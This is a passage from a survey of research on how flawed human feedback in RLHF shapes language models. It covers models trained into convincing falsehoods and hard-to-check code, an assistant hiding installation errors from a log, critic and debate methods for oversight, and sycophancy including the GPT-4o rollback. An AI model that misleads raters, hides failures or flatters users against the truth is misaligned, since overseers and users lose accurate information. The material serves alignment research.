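Approval rose but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The last column matters most for training. Suppose an approved answer scores 1, a rejected one −1 and an abstention 0. A model whose answers are always wrong would average −1 if they were graded against an answer key. If they were graded by raters who approve 65.1% of false answers, it would average 0.30, so it would score higher by answering than by abstaining.

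Wen and colleagues checked whether the result came from a few gullible raters or from raters making less effort. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting, so the result did not depend on a few people. Effort did not fall either. Raters used the full three minutes on passages from the model before and after its training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

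### How the wrong answers became more convincing

The models' answers included made-up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was more convincing after training. On a question about open-access journals, which are free to read, the untrained model's argument for the wrong answer relied on general remarks about publishers saving money. After training, the argument for the same answer included made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

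Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting answer A and ended by supporting B, which raters noticed. After training, they supported the same answer throughout, and the remaining fallacies were subtler, such as a plausible but mistaken causal claim.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the rater caught only the untrained model's error. The trained model's program had no helper functions and tangled nested loops, so the rater gave up on reading it and relied on tests. Training had also removed some of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

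Wen and colleagues tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. Their probe did little better than guessing on these programs, although a similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

The study's appendix contains the most encouraging result. The researchers repeated the training with an accurate reward, which counted only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Raters then judged 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, while approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Raters of programs also became better calibrated. The model's arguments about passages were generally unconvincing, because the training hadn't rewarded explanations, and raters often chose "not sure". So reinforcement learning seems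 to make a model misleading when it rewards answers that look right, but it doesn't do so by itself.

### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. The model therefore usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward couldn't reflect whether it had. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

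They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1), written reasoning and full passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern evidently depended on the experimental setup.

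Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is partly convincing, because raters often approve claims without looking them up. But a real rater who skims a passage has more information than a reward model that never sees it. The original paper also didn't mention either limitation.

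This criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people about passages. It weakens the findings about raters much less, because they did have the full passage and still approved most of the wrong answers. They were bad at spotting well-argued falsehoods, regardless of how the model came to write them. Chandna and colleagues ran no new study with raters and tested only one of the three settings.

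The programming result also holds up better. The code shortened about a third of the problems and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The remaining conclusion is narrower and rather plausible: a model trained against two easy tests gets good at passing easy tests, and raters who rely on them then approve its mistakes.

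Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that this incentive can make models generally indifferent to truth, which shows up as empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims as well as flattery. Some of this output contains no false statements, so even a rater who checked every fact would accept it.

### When raters can't see the whole job

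The raters of passages could in principle have found every error in the text, but raters often can't see the evidence they need. When a model searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the rater may see only the final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater imagines what might have happened, given what is visible, and scores the work by the average value of those possibilities. RLHF then favours whatever behaviour looks best given the rater's beliefs.

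In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package of Nvidia software. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so if the CUDA installation fails, the log doesn't mention it. A rater who sees no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

To illustrate when hiding a failure earns a higher score, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed. If the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability p, the rater scores that log at −6p.

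| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0 | 3 − 3p |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −6p |

If p is the share of silent logs that a rater thinks conceal a failure, hiding errors looks better to that rater than showing them whenever 3 − 3p is greater than 1, or p is below two thirds. Even a rater who thinks half of all silent logs conceal a failure would therefore teach the assistant to hide errors.

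Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, the software prints nothing when it installs correctly. A rater who takes the lack of output to mean that the assistant skipped the job will teach it to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

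Their main theorem covers cases in which the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not actually the best. It assumes that the same events always produce the same visible record. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained system must then lead the rater to overestimate it more, sacrifice real value to avoid being underestimated, or do both.

One remedy is to include the rater's beliefs in the calculation. If the developer knew p, the algorithm could work out what the rater would have said with full information. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated tests, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The standard method never found the best behaviour. The remedy can't always work. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, so feedback on logs can't reveal that the rater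 would object to that setting. Nobody knows p in practice, either. Lang and colleagues suggest giving raters the full record for some of the work, which costs more, or finding a reliable way to ask the model what it did.

### AI-written critiques

Raters might catch errors they would otherwise miss if something pointed them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads an answer and writes comments on its mistakes. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the team used the rankings for RLHF. Without the inserted bugs, the contractors would have had no known errors to check the critiques against. With them, they knew of at least one real bug and could tell whether a critique had found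 it.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When second raters rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers that it had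 flagged, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some of the reviewers. Even so, it suggests that a good deal of ChatGPT's training data rewarded flawed answers.

The critic also invented bugs, much more often than people did. Versions that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, so a developer has to balance missed errors against false alarms. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, their critiques covered about as many real problems as the model's own and included fewer imaginary bugs, but still more than those of contractors working alone.

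McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings would write better code, because that would have cost too much. They warn that a critic could replace people's biases with consistent ones of its own. This is a concern because training readily reinforces outputs that exploit a consistent error.

### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues tested what kind of help works best for checking facts. They built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the unaided raters. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better than the AI, so the team tried different forms of help on those sentences.

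Individual raters in this round were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with the fact-checker's search results and quotations. No other form of help reliably improved their accuracy. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences it had got right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had got wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

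Jain and colleagues then let the fact-checker decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest, with quotations, to groups of raters. The combination reached 91.3%, better than the fact-checker or the raters alone. But in the later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A company using such a tool would have to keep checking that it still helped.

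Paying people to be careful may not stop them from trusting an AI too much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had suggested. Those who viewed AI more favorably left more of its errors uncorrected, and a bonus for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment also earned more for correct verdicts, but they were still fooled.

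### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a different way to help raters, in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right. Each copy gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the researchers hoped that lying would be harder than telling the truth.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether human judges could choose the right answers to QuALITY questions without seeing the story. The debaters could see it, and software marked their quotations as genuine if they matched the text. With no help, the judges were right 60% of the time. They were right 78% of the time after questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, and 88% of the time after a debate. In earlier work, people who could read the story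 were right 89% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, more persuasive advisers made it less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. This was because persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer. Ordinary feedback training resembles the single-adviser setup, since a rater usually sees an answer along with the model's argument for it.

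Experiments with newer models and real-world topics have found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views did worst when the adviser argued against their beliefs, with their accuracy falling from 65.5% to 52.6%.

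Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and the team arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Human judges did best with a weighted vote among several of them after a debate, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

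The 2024 findings about raters therefore seem to hold for a much stronger model. People who heard only Claude's case for one answer did no better than chance at judging whether that answer was true. But the researchers told Claude to defend the false answer half the time, so this result doesn't show how often Claude misleads people in normal use.

Debate's gains also look less impressive because accuracy reached only 57.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. This may be partly because these judges had no verified quotations to settle factual disagreements between the debaters. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related topic that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was not statistically significant.

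Debate can fail in training, too. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another experiment that year found that debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

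Carro and colleagues cite evidence that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a person's birthday appears nowhere in a model's training data, a debate between two copies of that model will give the judge no information about the date.

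## What happens when raters prefer agreeable answers to true ones?

A rater who knows an answer is false may still prefer it if it agrees with the person who asked. When enough raters do this, RLHF rewards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy.

In ordinary speech, a sycophant flatters insincerely for personal gain. Researchers can't observe that motive in a language model, so they measure behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) distinguished five ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that researchers hadn't tested whether people perceive the models' answers as sycophantic.

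### What the preference labels reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence, from tests of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Assistants made some of these errors even though they could give the correct answer. One could identify John Donne as the author of his poem "Song", but went along with a user who attributed it to Sylvia Plath.

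All five assistants had gone through feedback training, so the team looked for a cause in the labels. They analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's raters had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

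Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answers raters preferred. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The labels therefore contained only a modest bias towards agreement, and the preference for truth worked against that bias when the user was wrong.

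Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

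These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary training, because the team chose each endorsement for its high reward from 4,096 attempts. The crowd workers were also judging answers to other people's misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Some may have been deceived by a persuasive error, like the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment, regardless of whether the answer agreed with anyone.

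Optimizing for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the team generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

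### How a modest preference becomes a large change

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), gives a mathematical account of when training increases agreement. The model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model gives each answer the probability

p_new(answer) = p_start(answer) · e^(s·r) / Z

where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of optimisation. If β is the weight on the drift penalty, s is 1/β, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation. Z is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of every answer by an exponential of its reward.

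Now take a question in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, so the average of A is the model's rate of agreement. After training, that average is the starting model's average of A · e^(s·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives

new rate − old rate = Cov(A, e^(s·r)) / Z

because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that the agreeing answers get larger multipliers on average than the correcting ones.

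For weak optimisation the formula becomes simpler. When s is small, e^(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r and Z is close to 1, so

new rate − old rate ≈ s · Cov(A, r) = s · p(1 − p) · gap

where p is the old rate of agreement and the gap is the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, and s is 2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, so the model now agrees 64% of the time. The approximation gives an increase of 2 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.24, which also leads to 64%. If s were 6, the true rate would be 93%, but the approximation would give an impossible 112%.

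Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The table shows the results for other preference rates, again starting from 40% agreement.

| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement after training, s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% of the time | −0.24 | 29% | 17% |
| 56% of the time | 0.24 | 52% | 69% |
| 62% of the time | 0.50 | 64% | 89% |

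A 56% preference for the agreeable answer is about as large as the biggest single effect in Anthropic's labels. With strong optimisation, it would produce a model that agrees with the false belief most of the time, while an equally small preference for the correction would remove more than half of the agreement.

Amplification also depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. With the gap and strength of the worked example, a model that starts by agreeing with the false belief 1% of the time would end at 2.7%. Amplification is therefore mainly a danger on questions where the starting model gives both true and false answers fairly often.

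Strong optimisation can reverse the direction in which agreement changes, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while corrections earn 0 except for one in fifty that is excellent and earns 5. Agreeing answers then have a much higher mean reward. With s at 0.5, agreement rises from 40% to 47%, but with s at 2 it falls to about 1%, because nearly all the probability goes to the excellent corrections. Similarly, a few unusually persuasive endorsements could make strong optimisation raise agreement even when corrections have the higher mean reward.

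### When rater bias creates the gap

Shapira and colleagues showed that the gap in reward can come only from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as the average is positive and large enough compared with the error.

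Training can reduce agreement even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so obviously wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so training would slightly reduce agreement.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second explanation is right, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

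They tested how often public reward models favour agreement. In each test question, the user asks something, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and hesitantly suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsements had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

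So the reward favoured the truth on the other questions. The team then had a model write several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This would also explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects.

The reward models in this test had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The two sets of answers also came from different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect style. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but the 30% to 40% figure may not apply to the much larger reward models that leading companies use.

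### The agreement penalty

If the gap causes the increase, subtracting something from the reward of agreeing answers should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest subtraction that would work. On questions where the user holds a false belief, every answer that endorses it loses

λ = (1/s) · ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(s·r) among the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ the same average among its correcting answers. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the worked example λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the gap, and agreement stays at 40%.

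They proved that this penalty produces the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the feedback taught. It doesn't remove the starting model's 40% of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among several answers. Applying the penalty widely is difficult because the developer needs software that reliably detects agreement, including implied agreement, and a strongly optimised model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. Someone also has to establish which of the users' beliefs are false. This is easy for a benchmark with an answer key, but with such a key the developer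 could also reward correct answers directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions fits ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons fairly well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had trained partly on those clicks. Within days the company withdrew the update because it was too sycophantic.

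OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

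In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May it gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

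In OpenAI's account, one reward had restrained the model's sycophancy and another had encouraged it, much as in the mathematics above. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. That data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but how much is unknown.

OpenAI's tests failed to catch the problem before release. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. None of the required tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

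A trial that measures whether users like a model can't reliably detect that the model has learned to please them. If people's approval is biased towards agreement, it is biased both as a reward in training and as a test of the trained model. The testers' vague unease was more useful here because it didn't come from measuring user approval.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics were good. It also planned to let volunteers try models early, change its training and hidden instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may be a better target than an immediate click, but a user who never discovers that an answer was false can remain satisfied with it indefinitely.

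### Stress and fatigue among raters

A rater's own state could affect their choice, as well as an answer's quality and whether it agrees with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress, low mood or tiring work could change which answers raters prefer. For example, a distressed rater might favour answers that offer immediate and intense emotional validation.

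Their main point is that collecting more labels averages out the effects of raters' good and bad days only if those effects are random and point in different directions. Suppose that rested raters choose equally often between a validating answer and a more measured one, that stressed raters prefer the validating answer 65% of the time, and that stressed raters provide 40% of the labels. The labels will then favour validation 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 50% = 56% of the time, and collecting a million more under the same conditions won't change that. Checking whether raters agree with each other wouldn't help either, since raters who work under the same conditions may share the bias.

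The mathematics shows that such a bias would survive averaging and could enter the reward model, but not that the bias exists. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes from people who label harmful content, and much less comes from people who rank answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their work as a hypothesis, with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, and don't claim it explains the behaviour of any existing model. Companies could test it fairly cheaply by recording when raters worked, for how long and on what, then checking whether preferences drift over a shift.

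### Is feedback really the cause?

If RLHF created sycophancy, models that have only been pretrained shouldn't show it. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether they do. Two papers from October 2026 examined openly available models at successive stages of training, and both found that some sycophancy is present before the models receive any feedback.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured the probability that a model gave to each option, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". This let them separate how far the sentence moves the model towards B from how large a lead the model's own answer had to begin with, which they call firmness. A simple count of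 changed answers mixes the two, because an answer changes only if the movement exceeds the lead.

Every pretrained model moved towards the option in the sentence, and moved further when the sentence came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. The later versions ranked the sources in the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons. Even the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. Much of this looks like a habit of continuing text in line with what came before it, which pretraining rewards.

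Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's preferred answer by two to twenty, while accuracy mostly changed little. The trained models therefore changed their answers less often, even when the user's claim moved them just as far. Because a larger lead makes wrong answers as hard to dislodge as right ones, this apparent progress against sycophancy also makes the models harder to correct.

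The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user gave no reason or alternative, the three pretrained models that could be tested this way largely kept their correct answers, but every post-trained version gave up more of them. On exam questions, the released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and 6% to 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions.

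So giving in to an objection seems to come from post-training, but not necessarily from raters' preferences. Models already did it after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised training gave in most, and training on preference labels then reduced the behaviour. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training was responsible. One possible cause is that example conversations mostly show users objecting for good reason and assistants then apologising.

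*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Huang and Cai (2026), covers far more of the training history, with 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. The test material was mainly 240 short moral accounts, including one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in some trials and "acceptable" in others, and then had the user disagree. They compared these trials with others in which the user made a neutral remark, because models often change their verdict even without pressure.

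In most model lines, the models already yielded to the user before post-training began. In OLMo 3 7B, for example, a user's opposing opinion added 24 percentage points to the chance that the model would reverse its answer at the end of the first stage of pretraining. Soon after the developers added text containing instructions and responses, the figure was 59 points. In another model, Apertus, the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Post-training as a whole raised the figure in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points.

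This seems to conflict with the finding that pretrained models keep their answers, but the experiments differ. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model would give up its own correct answer when the user offered no alternative. In Huang and Cai's main measure, the user stated the opposite view. They also assigned the verdict, so the model may have been reasonably dropping one it wouldn't have given.

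Post-training did determine which questions a model gave in to the user on. In the peanut story, the user's opinion raised the chance of a reversal from 12% to 94% in one model, but only from 49% to 60% in another built on the same pretrained Llama. The best predictor of where a released model would give in was the same model just before the end of post-training. Other models with the same pretraining were much less useful, so a company can't assume that tests on one model will reveal the weak points of related models.

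Together, the two papers suggest that much of a model's sycophancy comes from pretraining and copied examples, and that feedback then strengthens or weakens it depending on what it rewards. They count against the simpler claim that feedback creates sycophancy. The mathematics of amplification rests on the same assumption, since training can only multiply the probability of answers that the starting model already gives. But the studies used open models trained with published methods, which are quite unlike the mixture of rewards behind GPT-4o, so they don't show how much feedback contributes in the largest commercial systems.

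### When changing the answer is reasonable

Some of what these tests count as sycophancy may be sensible. People often know things that a model doesn't, and a model that never revised its answers would be a poor assistant. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that agreeing with a user's false claim is mostly a by-product of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information.

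One study gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, exam questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own belief, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The user did have some special influence, because an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

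If the models were trying to please the user, they should agree less when they're told the user won't see the answer. In some trials, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers, and this made little difference. That is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to win a particular reader's approval, but weaker evidence against feedback as a cause, because training on approval could produce a general habit of agreeing, whoever is reading.

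Models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the credible source's suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Instructing models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept information from reliable sources.

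Sycophancy and the acceptance of valid corrections appear to depend partly on the same internal weights. In two small open models, the researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples of updating on such sources, about a third were the same. Zeroing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise or the endorsement of users' moral views, so those may be separate problems with separate remedies.

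Counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't show whether the changes were justified. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, put pressure on eleven commercial models in about 760,000 trials. On arithmetic, where the right answer is known, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. On moral questions, the models that yielded most when the user stated an opinion weren't the ones that yielded most when the user simply challenged the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 percentage points.

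A developer who trains against a single such score could easily get a more stubborn model instead of a more accurate one. The agreement penalty is more targeted in principle, since it applies only when the user is wrong. But if the two abilities share as much machinery in large models as they do in small ones, it could still make a model slower to accept a true correction. Detecting this would require a test that includes users who are right.

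## How much rater error can training tolerate?

Raters can make many mistakes without harming training much, as long as they make different ones. Collecting more labels cancels out independent mistakes but not shared ones, as the example of the stressed raters showed.

### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose that one of two answers is better and that each rater picks the other one with probability e, independently of the rest. If e is below one half, the better answer still wins on average. Its expected share of the votes exceeds the other's by (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. Chance variation in the vote shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so the number needed to make the lead equally clear grows as

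1 / (1 − 2e)²

A rater error rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many labels as an error rate of zero, 25% requires 4 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each rater has error rate e and their mistakes are independent, (1 − e)² + e² = 0.73 and e is about 16%. Training with that error rate takes roughly twice as many labels as training with error-free ones. A majority of five such raters would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

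Now suppose the raters also share a misconception on 30% of the items. They still slip 16% of the time, but on these items they give the right label only when they slip.

| Raters per item | Wrong verdicts, independent mistakes only | Wrong verdicts, with a shared misconception on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 3% | 31% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 30% |

The 30% is an error floor, meaning that more feedback of the same kind can't reduce it. The developer wouldn't notice it by checking how often raters agree. Raters still agree 73% of the time on the misconceived items, because each one departs from the common view as often as before.

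Even without misconceptions, the 3% estimate is too low, because some items are harder than others. Raters would also agree 73% of the time if they always agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 54%. A majority vote of five raters would still be random on that 54%.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates labelling errors by source, which helps predict which errors extra labels can fix. If a rater marks a claim about Venus as true one day and false the next, repeating the question averages out the error. If a rater without medical knowledge keeps rejecting a true claim about vitamin D, adding raters who have that knowledge helps. But some items mislead even careful, knowledgeable raters, and adding more such raters doesn't help. The team found evidence of all three kinds of error in a set of labels about whether one sentence follows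 from another.

### Experiments with random mistakes

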